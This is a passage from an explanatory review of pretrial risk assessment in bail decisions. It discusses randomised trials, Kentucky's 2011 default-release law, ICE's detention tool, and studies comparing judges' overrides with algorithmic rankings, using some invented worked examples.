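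The Access to Justice Lab (2019) also ran this kind of trial in Polk and Linn counties, Iowa, but when it reported, too few cases had finished to provide credible evidence of an effect in either direction. Griffin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the lab was still studying other jurisdictions and would report the combined results to Dane County.

### Triage scores

The five-to-one comparison treats every new arrest after release as a result of the release. But some of those people would have paid cash bail, gone home and been arrested again anyway. A risk score cannot identify them, because it predicts only what happens if the judge imposes no bail or other conditions.

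Imai and colleagues propose a triage score, which predicts conduct under each order the judge could make. With two possible orders there are four kinds of defendant:

| Type | New arrest if released? | New arrest with cash bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

A triage score gives the probability that a defendant belongs to each type. The judge or the court system then has to assign a loss to each combination of type and order, reflecting how bad it would be. The best order is the one with the lowest expected loss.

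Suppose two defendants, Ana and Ben, each have a 40% chance of a new arrest if released, so a risk score ranks them equally. Cash bail would cut that chance to 10% for Ana but only to 38% for Ben. If a new arrest counts as a harm of 1 and a cash bail order as a harm of 0.2, release has an expected harm of 0.40 for each defendant. Cash bail has an expected harm of 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 for Ana and 0.38 + 0.20 = 0.58 for Ben, so cash bail is the better choice in Ana's case and release is the better choice in Ben's.

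The framework can also include regret, an added loss when a judge sets bail for someone who would have behaved without it. Each defendant has a 60% chance of being such a person. If regret is set at 0.25, the expected loss from cash bail for Ana rises by 0.15 to 0.45, and release becomes the better order for both defendants.

Nobody can see how one person behaves under two different orders, so the method needs assumptions. The total loss must be the sum of the losses assigned to what happened and to what would have happened, as it is for Ana. Judges' orders must also be unrelated to defendants' later conduct once the researchers account for everything in the judges' files. This second assumption would fail if, for example, stricter judges worked particular shifts and the police arrested different kinds of people during those shifts.

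Imai and colleagues apply the framework to the Utah trial and find that triage scores give substantively different results from risk scores, both in evaluating decisions and in finding the best rule. They did not build a triage score for courts to use. The value of such a score would depend on how many defendants are preventable. If the figure is about 5%, as Griffin and colleagues estimate for Dane County, most defendants would have a low probability of being preventable, which is the only probability that can justify cash bail.

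### Do judges carry the score into other cases?

Both trials compare the same judges' decisions in cases with and without a score. If a judge learns from the scores and applies what he learned to the cases without one, those cases no longer show how he would decide without the tool. Hanson told Greiner and colleagues that as he got to know the PSA, he thought he became better at guessing what it would have shown in cases without a printout. He could not be sure of his guesses, because the assessors had searched more records than he had.

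Suppose a judge who has never seen a PSA would set cash bail for 40% of the defendants recommended for it. After a year of seeing the score in half of cases, the judge sets cash bail for 52% of these defendants when the score is shown and 46% when it isn't. The trial's estimated effect would be 6 percentage points, although adopting the tool had raised the rate by 12 points, from 40% to 52%, when the score was shown.

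Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate four effects that such a trial mixes together:

| Effect | Comparison at a given date |
|---|---|
| Global | A judge who has always had the score, against one who never has |
| Immediate | A judge seeing a score for the first time, against one who never has |
| Habituation | A judge who has always had the score, against one seeing it for the first time |
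| Skilling | A judge who has just lost the score, against one who never had it |

A county deciding whether to adopt the PSA needs to know the global effect, which is the sum of the immediate effect and habituation. Hanson's guesses are an example of skilling, which can also do harm if judges lose the habit of assessing risk for themselves.

Randomising case by case can bias the estimate in either direction. A trial that shows judges the score in only half their cases will understate the tool's eventual influence if they rely on it more as they get used to it, and overstate that influence if they tire of alerts and start to ignore them. Wang and Baiocchi show that such trials give biased estimates in both situations, and when judges gradually learn how far to trust the tool. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance in their literature review, most of them medical, only 51 dealt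 with the problem.

Imai and colleagues tested the Dane County data for such carry-over and found none, but Wang and Baiocchi point out that the test may have been too weak to detect it. Using only first arrests ensures that the judge cannot remember an earlier printout for the same person. The judge could still apply general lessons from other people's printouts, such as giving more weight to a pending charge.

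The published results also offer weak evidence against a large carry-over. If Hanson's learning had steadily closed the gap between the groups, the gap should be smaller over the whole trial than in the first year. It was 8 points in the early data and 13 points over the full trial. The evidence is weak because the first figure covers all defendants recommended for cash bail, while the second covers those with a new-arrest score of 5.

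Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomising judges instead of cases. Some judges would always receive the score, some would never receive it, and others would start or stop receiving it on different dates. Comparing these groups would give estimates of all four effects, but the estimates would be less precise than those from randomising the same number of cases. A state with many bail judges could use this design, but Dane County could not have, because one commissioner heard nearly all the cases.

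## From advice to automatic outcome: how much the rules bind the decision

The commissioner in Dane County and the judges in Utah could ignore the printout without explaining themselves. Other places make it harder to depart from a recommendation, and some release people without asking a judge. Albright places these arrangements on a spectrum from no algorithm, to predictions alone, to predictions with a recommendation, to rules that determine the outcome. Judges can ignore some recommendations without explanation, but others stand unless the judge gives a reason.

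| Arrangement | A real rule | What a departure requires |
|---|---|---|
| Score without advice | Kentucky until June 2011: a court officer could tell the judge the defendant's risk level | Nothing, because there is no advice to depart from |
| Score with a recommendation | Dane County, 2017–2019: the printout recommended a signature bond or cash bail | Nothing |
| Default that needs a reason | Kentucky from 8 June 2011: no cash bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants | A stated reason |
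| Automatic release | Harris County, under its 2019 settlement: prompt release without payment in most misdemeanour cases | The case must fall into one of six exceptions |

The Harris County rule uses the charge and the defendant's release status instead of a risk score, but a legislature could write the same kind of rule for low scores. Automatic detention for high scores would be much harder to defend legally, because people would lose their liberty without a hearing.

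If jail staff apply the Harris County rule as written, it determines the outcome for every defendant it covers. Defendants in the six excepted categories still go before a magistrate, so their outcomes are as uncertain as before.

### Why firmer advice can make orders harder to predict

As the rules tighten, orders at a given score can become less predictable before they become more predictable. Suppose a court releases 31% of its low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without cash bail, which was Kentucky's rate in the spring of 2011, and a new rule recommends releasing all of them. In Raji and Liu's model, a judge who disagrees with the recommendation follows it anyway with probability *J*, so the release rate becomes 0.31 + 0.69*J*.

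| *J* | Released without cash bail | Variance of the order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (judges ignore the advice) | 31% | 0.214 |
| 0.22 | 46% | 0.249 |
| 0.55 | 69% | 0.214 |
| 0.80 | 86% | 0.119 |
| 1 (the advice is binding) | 100% | 0 |

When a recommendation goes against what most judges already do, it makes individual orders easier to predict only if judges follow it in more than 55% of the cases where they would otherwise have decided differently. Estimates of this share, *J*, from Dane County, Utah and the mid-Atlantic city are all between about 10% and 25%, and at those values the recommendation makes orders harder to predict. A recommendation that matches what most judges already do makes orders easier to predict at any value of *J*.

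### Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976. In the spring of 2011, a pretrial officer interviewed each person booked into jail, worked out a score, and phoned a judge within 24 hours. The judge decided in a few minutes. The officer could mention the risk level on the call but did not have to.

From 8 June 2011, House Bill 463 required the officer to give the risk level on these calls and recommended release without payment for anyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge who wanted cash bail for a low- or moderate-risk defendant had to give a reason, but Albright reports that a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

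*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the Minneapolis Fed, prints the points table that Kentucky used at the time. The table had twelve questions and a maximum of 24 points, including 7 for a new charge while another case was pending. A total of 0–5 counted as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high, and the judge heard only the level.

Under this table, Cole would get 7 points for the pending case, 2 for the misdemeanour conviction and 2 for the missed court date. If nothing else on the form applies, the total is 11, which is moderate risk, so the law would recommend release without payment. But the form adds 2 points if the officer cannot verify a local address and a year's residence in the area, and 1 point if the officer cannot verify a means of support. If both checks fail, Cole has 14 points, counts as high risk and gets no recommendation. Although the rule for the judge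 is firm, whether it applies to Cole depends on whether somebody answers the officer's calls that morning.

The legislature set the cutoff far from existing practice. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32% without cash bail. A cutoff matching that rate would have covered scores below 4 instead of below 14. The same predictions could have been used with either cutoff, so choosing 14 was a policy decision about how many people should have to pay for release.

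Law professor Megan Stevenson was the first to study the law's effects. The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, with larger gains for people at low or moderate risk, The Intercept (2020) reported. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the outlet. Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* found that nearly 60% of cases were still subject to money bail.

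The wording of a default is therefore a poor guide to how tightly it binds judges. Giving a reason also gets easier with repetition. A judge who has said "flight risk" five hundred times no longer has to think about it, and nothing in Albright's account suggests that anyone checked the reasons. The decline may also have another cause. Kentucky stopped using this points table in mid-2013 and now uses the PSA, so judges in 2016 were responding to a different tool.

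Even the initial 13-point gain reduced jailing less than its size suggests. In a policy brief on Kentucky and on a sentencing reform in Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the reforms had little to no effect on incarceration. This is probably partly because many people who get cash bail pay it and go home, so they would have been released either way. If 60% of the defendants affected would have paid, a 13-point fall in cash bail would keep only about another 5% of all defendants out of jail.

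### Adding advice to a score that judges already had

When a court introduces a score and a recommendation on the same day, researchers cannot tell which of them changed the judges' behaviour. In Kentucky, the two effects can be separated because judges had access to risk levels before and after the law, the formula stayed the same from 18 March 2011 to 30 June 2013, and the new recommendation covered only defendants with fewer than 14 points. Albright used about 131,000 first bail decisions from this period to isolate the recommendation's effect.

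Another provision of the law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, which could have changed the mix of defendants in front of judges. Albright therefore excluded every offence that the citation rule covered.

In the simplest comparison, which is over time, release without payment rose by 15 percentage points among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, from a base of 31%, or by about half. High-risk defendants saw no similar rise. This agrees well with Stevenson's figure, since a 15-point rise for 90% of defendants is a rise of 13.5 points overall.

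The same default made orders easier to predict for defendants with clean records and harder to predict for those with long ones. For defendants with zero points on the risk scale, the release rate rose by 14.8 percentage points from 60%, which reduced the variance of their orders from 0.24 to 0.19. For those with 13 points, it rose by 10.1 percentage points from 18%, which increased the variance from 0.15 to 0.20.

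Albright's other comparison covers only defendants near the cutoff. After the law took effect, release without payment was 12.7 percentage points more common just below a score of 14 than at 14. The recommendation explains only part of that gap, because the label also changes from moderate to high at 14, and more of the defendants above the cutoff have a prior felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. That is an increase of about 40% over the 16% release rate of defendants with a score of 14.

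However, some judges may not have asked for the risk level until the law made it compulsory, so for them the law supplied a prediction as well as a recommendation. Albright estimated how often judges heard the risk level before the law by using the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap in release rates at that boundary was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it. If judges respond equally to a label whenever they hear one, they heard it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9/9.9).

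Some of the 6.2 points could come from judges hearing labels that would not have reached them before the law, but this applies to only 20% of cases. The pre-law gap of 6.5 points at the high-risk cutoff reflects labels that reached judges in the other 80%, so the full effect of the label is at most 6.5/0.8, or 8.1 points. Newly heard labels therefore account for at most a fifth of that, or 1.6 points, which leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation alone. The published range of 30–40% comes from these bounds.

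That range is uncertain because it ignores the sampling error around the central estimates and relies on less than three months of pre-law data. If judges had been hearing the label in only half of cases before the law, the label's full effect could be as large as 13 points. Newly heard labels in the other half could then account for up to 6.5 points, enough to explain the entire 6.2-point jump.

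Another test in the same paper does not depend on the 80% figure. Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, 7% of the cases. A judge learns almost nothing from being told that such people are low risk, yet their rate of release without payment rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 66%. This result is more persuasive, and together with the comparison at the cutoff it makes a good case that a recommendation has an effect of its own.

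### Does the recommendation take the blame?

Albright argues that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging for the judge. If a judge follows a lenient recommendation and the release goes wrong, the judge can share the blame with the legislature that wrote the recommendation.

An invented example shows how this changes orders. Suppose jailing a defendant brings the judge 1 unit of criticism or regret, and cash bail leads to jail 60% of the time, for an expected 0.6 units. Misconduct after a lenient order brings 4 units, so the judge expects fewer units from a lenient order as long as the chance of misconduct is below 15%. If some of the blame falls on the recommendation and the judge's 4 units drop to 3, that limit rises to 20%. A defendant whose chance of misconduct the judge puts at 18% is now released without cash bail, although the judge's forecast has not changed. In the earlier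 model, this means the release threshold *τ* has risen while *h* has stayed the same.

This theory predicts the pattern in Kentucky, with more leniency below the cutoff and no change above it. Several other theories predict it too.

- **Information.** Judges who already knew the risk level learned nothing new about the individual defendant. But "moderate risk" is a vague label, and some judges may have taken the law as a sign that moderate-risk people misbehave less often than they had thought. The increase among misdemeanour defendants with no risk factors counts against this as the main explanation, since there was little about those people to reassess.
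- **Effort.** After the law, cash bail required a reason and release did not. The effort was tiny, but so was the time available for each call.
- **Obedience.** Judges may simply have done what the legislature asked because they think judges should.

Albright's data cannot separate blame from effort or obedience as explanations, because all three operate only below the cutoff. The direct evidence for blame is anecdotal. Albright cites reporting that New York City judges routinely said they had released people only because the law forced them to. Albright also cites a Milwaukee case in which the district attorney faced calls for removal over a low bail that did not fit the risk assessment. Judge Hall's remarks to Esthappan about citing a score when a victim wanted the defendant held are also anecdotal.

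The fading effect counts against the theory that judges follow recommendations to avoid blame. The legislature's recommendation was still in force in 2016 and should have protected judges from blame as well as it did in 2011, though perhaps that protection weakened as the law became familiar. The pattern fits at least as well with judges complying at first out of obedience, or because the recommendation had their attention, and then returning to their routines. Albright's results are therefore much stronger evidence that recommendations change orders than of why they do.

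### Two months in Travis County

Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin, had no research-based risk score until 14 January 2013, when it began scoring most defendants. Its tool adds up points for age, missed court dates, past jail terms, employment, housing and drug abuse. Pretrial officers often turned the score into a recommendation and, if it favoured release, passed it to the judge, who did not have to follow it.

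Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared defendants booked just before that date with those booked just after it. This method, a regression discontinuity, works if nothing else changed on the same day. The county had not announced the date, so nobody could plan an arrest around it, and the researchers found no sudden change in the number of defendants and only a couple of tiny differences in their characteristics. They also tested 910 earlier dates as if the policy had started on each one, and about 98% showed a smaller jump in release without payment than the real date did.

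The actual increase was 3–5 percentage points. Detention beyond two days fell by about 3 points. Only about 80% of defendants got a score after the change, so the effect on those who did was perhaps a quarter larger. Poor defendants seem to have gained the most, though the difference between them and better-off defendants could be due to chance.

The effect lasted about two months. Staff at the county's pretrial office told the researchers that judges and officers had received training around the launch, and that enthusiasm for the new policy may have worn off. In the version that Sloan and colleagues published in 2025, release without payment rose by 6.5% and detention fell by 8.5%, again for no more than two months. The evidence that the effect faded is weaker than the evidence that it occurred, because it comes from tracking monthly rates, and something else could have changed in March.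 But the effect in Kentucky also faded, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the sentencing tool's influence in Virginia declined over time.

A short trial's result can therefore depend on when it runs. In Travis County, an evaluation that ended in February 2013 would have shown that the tool worked, while one that started in April might have shown no effect.

### A county where judges went the other way

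Copp, Casey and colleagues (2022), in *Pretrial risk assessment instruments in practice*, studied a large county in the southeastern United States that had introduced a new risk tool. They found little evidence that people spent less time in jail afterwards or that more of them were released without paying. They attribute this largely to judges, who frequently replaced the tool's recommendation with a more punitive one, particularly for Black and Latino defendants, and often added a financial condition.

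A before-and-after comparison in one county cannot rule out that other changes hid a real effect. But it adds to the Kentucky and Travis County results by showing the direction in which judges depart from the recommendations. If judges who depart are mainly harsher than the table recommends, a table that recommends release for most defendants will produce a mixture of release and cash bail, while a table that recommends detention may come much closer to determining the outcome.

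Judges do not always lean that way. In the mid-Atlantic city, they overrode detention recommendations at a much higher rate than release recommendations, though in many of those overrides the judge set bail and the defendant paid it.

Prosecutors also influence how often judges follow the default recommendation. *From Bright Plots to Blind Spots* covers 372 hearings observed in two New Jersey courts after the state's bail reform. Prosecutors asked for a departure from the risk-based recommendation on pretrial monitoring in 16% of cases, and judges granted most of those requests, adding supervision. In 39% of cases, the observers saw at least one sign that the judge had cut the review short. High compliance with recommendations may therefore be partly due to judges having little time to consider alternatives.

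### Immigration officers and a tool that stopped recommending release

The Risk Classification Assessment, an automated tool used by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), is the closest thing to a binding algorithm in this literature, though its recommendations are formally only advice. ICE arrests migrants and decides whether to hold them while their cases proceed, and its officers have used the tool since 2012 to help decide whom to detain. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, were the first researchers to obtain the algorithm and publish how it works. They argue that political preferences drive it more than flight risk or danger.

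Until 5 June 2017, the tool could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor without a recommendation. That day, ICE removed the option to recommend release and made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. From then on, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions before and after that date. The chance of release, outright or on bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. The tool was now recommending detention for people it would previously have treated more leniently, but officers could still release them against its advice. If officers had been judging each case for themselves, they should have done this much more often, but they did it only slightly more. Supervisors offset some of this increase by overruling more of the officers'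 decisions to release.

The officers' deference to the tool depended on what it recommended. Before the change, they overrode its release recommendations well over half the time but virtually never overrode a recommendation to detain. *J* was therefore below one half for release and close to 1 for detention, within the same agency and with the same software. Hausman knows of no court where judges have virtually never overridden a detention recommendation. In the Virginia sentencing study, for example, judges rejected 57% of the recommendations to divert an offender from prison and 27% of the recommendations against diversion.

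The variance of outcomes fell accordingly, from 0.09 at a release rate of 10% to 0.048 at 5%. By this measure, a migrant's outcome became nearly twice as predictable, even though no new rule bound the officers. In Kentucky, by contrast, a published law with a formal default had raised the variance for most defendants.

The obvious difference between ICE officers and judges is job security. An officer answers to a supervisor who can reverse the decision and writes the officer's appraisals, whereas a judge answers to voters or to nobody in particular. Officers may have followed the detention recommendations because they expected their superiors to insist on them, because they wanted to detain people anyway, or because they alone would have had to explain a release against the tool's advice. Hausman favours the officers' lack of independence as an explanation, but says only that it "might" be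 the reason.

The study has a limitation that Albright's does not, because ICE changed how the tool scored flight risk at the same time as it changed the recommendations. Some of the fall in releases could therefore come from officers reacting to higher risk scores. The method also measures the change around June 2017 and gives little evidence of whether it lasted.

Kentucky also made its change more openly than ICE did. Its legislature passed the cutoff as a public statute, and anyone could read that it wanted fewer people to pay bail. ICE made a large change in detention policy by editing software, and Hausman argues that an agency should make such changes transparently.

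### What the pooled estimates add

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report on a 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, which pooled 22 studies that did not assign the tool at random and gave its results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. An odds ratio compares the odds with and without the tool, and a value of 1 means no difference.

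| Outcome | Pooled odds ratio | Invented rate without the tool | Implied rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incarceration | 0.63 | 50% | 39% |
| Reoffending | 0.85 | 30% | 27% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, but that seems to understate the reduction in incarceration. A fall from 50% to 39% would be about twice the drop in cash bail in the Utah trial, and the Dane County trial found no significant difference in days in jail.

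Bias is the more likely explanation for the gap. Viljoen and colleagues rated more than half of the studies at serious risk of bias and judged the overall strength of the evidence to be low. Courts often adopt a risk score together with other reforms, as Dane County and Kentucky did. Comparing jail numbers before and after such a change counts the effects of the other reforms as effects of the score. The comparison may also include a temporary rise in compliance in the first months but not what happens later.

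The pooled fall in reoffending is also hard to reconcile with Kentucky, where missed court dates and pretrial crime rose, according to Sloan and colleagues' summary of Stevenson's results. Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles and found little evidence of effects on racial and ethnic disparities, but they too reported a shortage of high-quality studies. Averaging more studies reduces the role of chance but doesn't correct a fault that most of them share, so the pooled figures deserve less weight than the evidence from the Kentucky cutoff or the two randomised trials.

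## Whether judges' departures from the recommendation improve decisions

A judge who overrides a recommendation presumably thinks it is wrong for that defendant. If the judge releases someone despite a recommendation to detain, court records will later show whether that person returned to court, but if the judge jails someone despite a recommendation to release, nobody will ever know how that person would have behaved. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because judges' decisions determine which defendants have an outcome, or label, in the data.

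Researchers can fill in the missing outcomes for jailed defendants by assuming that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Stevenson and Doleac did this when they simulated the effects of Virginia's sentencing tool. The assumption fails if judges make good use of private information. Suppose two defendants have the same score and the judge jails the one who has just threatened a witness. Assuming that this defendant would have behaved like the other one makes the judge's decision look less useful than it was.

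For the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues also calculated the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm, first assuming that every jailed defendant would have misbehaved if released, and then that none would have. The share ranged from 0% to 98%, which is too wide a range to be useful.

### What lenient judges reveal

If quasi-random assignment gives each judge a similar mix of defendants, the outcomes for a judge who released everyone would show how the whole group behaves when released. Few judges are that lenient, but researchers can estimate those outcomes from how results vary with release rates among the other judges.

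Suppose three judges get comparable defendants and release 70%, 80% and 90% of them. Among those released, 14%, 16% and 18% respectively commit misconduct. The misconduct rate rises two points for every ten-point increase in the release rate, so extending that straight line to a release rate of 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 20%. Counting only the people the judges released would give about 16%.

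Out of every 100 defendants, 20 would misbehave if released. The strictest judge releases 70, and about 10 of those misbehave. The other 10 must be among the 30 the judge jails, so about a third of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved if released.

This works only if the line stays straight beyond 90%, where the example has no data. If every judge jails the last ten defendants in each hundred for good reason, and 60% of them would misbehave if released, the true figure would be about 22%. The estimate can also be wrong if more lenient judges tend to have poorer judgement. If the most lenient judge is careless, some of the 18% comes from carelessness, and the estimate of 20% is too high.

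Angelova and colleagues drew such lines through the results of 62 judges. They estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released (standard error 1.0), and 13.8% of those with a release recommendation (standard error 0.8). A more flexible curve gave 13.5% and 12.8%. The rate for the second group is easier to estimate because many judges release nearly all low-scoring defendants, so the line extends only slightly beyond the data.

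### Separating skill from leniency

A low misconduct rate does not prove that a judge is good at choosing whom to release. A strict judge may see little misconduct simply because few defendants get out. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If judge *j* releases a share *R*ⱼ of defendants, they work out what would have happened if the court had released the same share in order of score, lowest first. Their measure is:

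Δⱼ = *M*ⱼ − *M*ₐ(*R*ⱼ)

Here *M*ⱼ is the misconduct rate among the defendants whom the judge released, and *M*ₐ(*R*ⱼ) is the estimated rate among those whom the court would have released by score. A positive Δⱼ means that the judge's choices led to more misconduct than the algorithm's ranking would have. With some invented figures for the algorithm, the three judges compare like this:

| Judge | Release rate | Misconduct, judge's choices | Misconduct, algorithm's ranking | Δ |
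|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 14% | 12% | +2 |
| Middle | 80% | 16% | 14% | +2 |
| Lenient | 90% | 18% | 17% | +1 |

The lenient judge has the highest misconduct rate but comes closest to the algorithm. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the algorithm does would have a Δ of zero at any release rate. Any other value must come from ranking defendants differently, so Δ measures skill rather than leniency.

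Some outcomes are also missing for the algorithm, because judges jailed some of the people it ranks as safe. Angelova and colleagues estimated these outcomes by fitting the same kind of line for defendants below a given score, then repeating this for a series of cutoffs.

### Sixty-two judges against their algorithm

In the city's 37,855 cases, the judges departed from 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations. At the same release rates, misconduct among the people they released was on average 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than under the algorithm, with a standard error of 0.5 points.

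Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. In the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, they repeat the 90% and 10% estimates and again describe most judges' overrides as no better than random.

The working paper's figures show roughly where the extra misconduct comes from. About 29% of the defendants whom judges released against a detention recommendation went on to misbehave. The extrapolation implies that only about 9% of those whom judges jailed against a release recommendation would have misbehaved if released. The 9% estimate has a standard error of around 7 points, but even if the true rate were 20%, the judges would have done better to jail the first group and release the second.

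The comparison with random release is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. The share of judges who did worse than chance has a standard error of 14 points, so the true figure could be below half. The comparison also relies on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would misbehave if released. That is lower than the 15.9% rate among defendants whom judges did release, which implies that those in jail were less likely to misbehave, at a rate of about 9%. If the 14.7% estimate were two points too low, the rate for those in jail would be about 20%, and judges on average would be doing better than chance.

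Angelova and colleagues also point out that if the city released everyone, the misconduct rate among released defendants would be lower than it is now. But more people would be out of jail, so on their figures the number of defendants who misbehave would rise from about 13 to about 15 per 100 arrests.

The 90% figure is an estimate, not a count of judges. Because individual results are noisy, the researchers assumed that judges' true values of Δ follow a bell curve and estimated how much of the curve lies above zero. The raw share of judges who did worse than the algorithm was substantially lower. But a method that does not assume a bell curve gave 92%, and a version that extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge, then assumed the best case for judges, still gave 87%.

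The differences between judges also persist over time, which luck would not explain. Among the 54 judges with enough cases, if a judge's results in the first half of the period predicted a Δ one point higher than a colleague's, that judge's Δ in the second half was about 0.7 points higher on average.

### What the better judges do differently

To find out what better judges do, the researchers sorted judges into two groups, although they could rarely be sure about any one judge. They called a judge low-skill if there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm, and high-skill otherwise. Compared with the algorithm, low-skill judges raised misconduct by 3.5 points and high-skill judges lowered it by 1.5. These averages imply that the high-skill group heard about a fifth of the cases, so it probably includes some judges who did no better than the algorithm.

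The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. Experience, politics and a law degree did not predict skill. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group (standard error 12). This was the only clear result among eight characteristics, and with eight tests there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one would look significant by luck.

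The researchers trained a program to imitate each group's release decisions using only the facts that the algorithm uses. The two programs did about equally well, and slightly worse than the algorithm, so the groups seem to read the recorded facts in much the same way. The high-skill judges did better than their program and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs, probably because private information helped the high-skill judges and misled the low-skill ones.

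Judges in this city usually decide from a printed report before they speak to the defendant, and the researchers had copies of the reports. Low-skill judges were harsher than high-skill judges on people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, which are weak predictors of risk. They were more lenient towards people charged with violence against an adult and people with aggravating factors noted by pretrial staff, both of which predict misconduct. But these habits explain only a small part of the gap. The recorded facts and the private facts in the report together explain about 1 of the low-skill judges' 3.5 extra points.

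High-skill judges were also about 10 percentage points less likely to set monetary bail, 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision. These differences could account for some of their measured skill at choosing whom to release. If drug treatment or supervision prevents some misconduct, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate without predicting misconduct any better.

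The groups may also differ in how they react to shocking cases. The fall in releases after a judge hears about a violent crime by someone on pretrial release came from the low-skill judges, whose release rate dropped by 5.6 points over four shifts, while the high-skill judges' rate barely moved. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the low-skill judges' release rate at its lowest two shifts after the case, about 12 points below normal. But the estimates for both groups are imprecise, and the difference between them is just short of statistical significance.

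Twenty-eight of the judges also answered a survey about what they consider when setting bail. High-skill judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, and less on demographic facts such as race. That fits their use of treatment conditions, but 28 responses are weak evidence.

### Judges in New York City

The earlier benchmark for this research is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 study of New York City by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. They trained a machine learning model on about 758,000 bail decisions from 2008 to 2013 and compared its forecasts with what judges did. To get around selective labels, the problem that outcomes are known only for people whom judges released, they started with the people released by lenient judges. They then used the model to choose the riskiest of them for jail until the release rate matched a stricter judge's. Everyone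 still released had a known outcome.

"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimates that releasing people according to its model could cut crime, which here mostly means missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Alternatively, New York City could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, not just the next-riskiest defendants. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they released risky people with minor charges and jailed safe people with serious ones, a pattern that Judge Garcia's drug and gun cases fit.

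Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with a model that the judges never saw. Angelova and colleagues asked whether a judge who has the algorithm's advice can improve on it. They also tried a model like the New York one in the mid-Atlantic city. It lowered misconduct by only 0.4 points more than the city's simple point system did, and 95% of judges did worse than the model.

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, objects that the New York comparison pools all the judges, which is valid only if they share the same aims and private information. A judge with different values or better information can depart from a model's ranking without making a mistake. Rambachan therefore tests each judge separately, asking whether any combination of values and private information could justify that judge's decisions.

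The test has to limit what judges may care about, because otherwise any decision could pass. One version allows for a judge treating people differently because of their age or race, but assumes that the judge cares about a criminal record only as evidence of risk. Suppose that, among defendants of the same age group and race who went before one judge, 50% of the high-risk people the judge released missed court, and at most 30% of the low-risk people the judge jailed would have done so. The judge has then ranked the two groups in the wrong order, and no private information can justify it. The 30% limit comes from more lenient judges, who released many similar people.

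*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) covers the 25 busiest judges, who heard 243,118 cases. At least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in predicting missed court dates when the test let judges care about race and age. The figure was 32% when the test let them care about race and a felony charge instead. The mistakes came from not distinguishing sharply enough between people with very low and very high predicted risk, and every judge passed the test in the middle of the range.

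This 20% is consistent with the 90% from the mid-Atlantic city. Rambachan counts only judges whose decisions nothing could justify under the test's assumptions, so 20% is a minimum, and the other judges may also have made mistakes that the test cannot prove. Angelova and colleagues assume that judges should care only about misconduct and ask who does worse than the algorithm on average, a much easier test to fail.

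Rambachan also estimates the effect of letting an algorithm make some or all of the decisions. Replacing judges only where they make systematic mistakes, at the extremes of risk, never made outcomes worse and improved them by up to 20% on a combined measure of missed court dates and detention. Replacing judges entirely could make outcomes up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight the measure gives to detention. Judges may therefore know something useful about defendants at intermediate risk.

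### Why the Dane County commissioner did better than the tool

In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found, the commissioner made fewer errors than the PSA alone would have. This looks like the opposite of the mid-Atlantic result, but the two studies compare different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues took the tool's recommendations as they stood, including how strict they were. An invented court with 100 defendants, of whom 20 would misbehave if released, shows how much this matters:

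| Who decides | Released | Released and misbehaved | Jailed but would have behaved | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 75 | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| Tool, at its own cutoff | 64 | 9 | 25 | 34 |
| Tool, at the judge's release rate | 75 | 11 | 16 | 27 |

The judge makes fewer errors than the tool does at the tool's own cutoff, as happened in Dane County. With a milder cutoff, the same tool's scores do better than the judge on the same defendants, which is the result found in the mid-Atlantic city.

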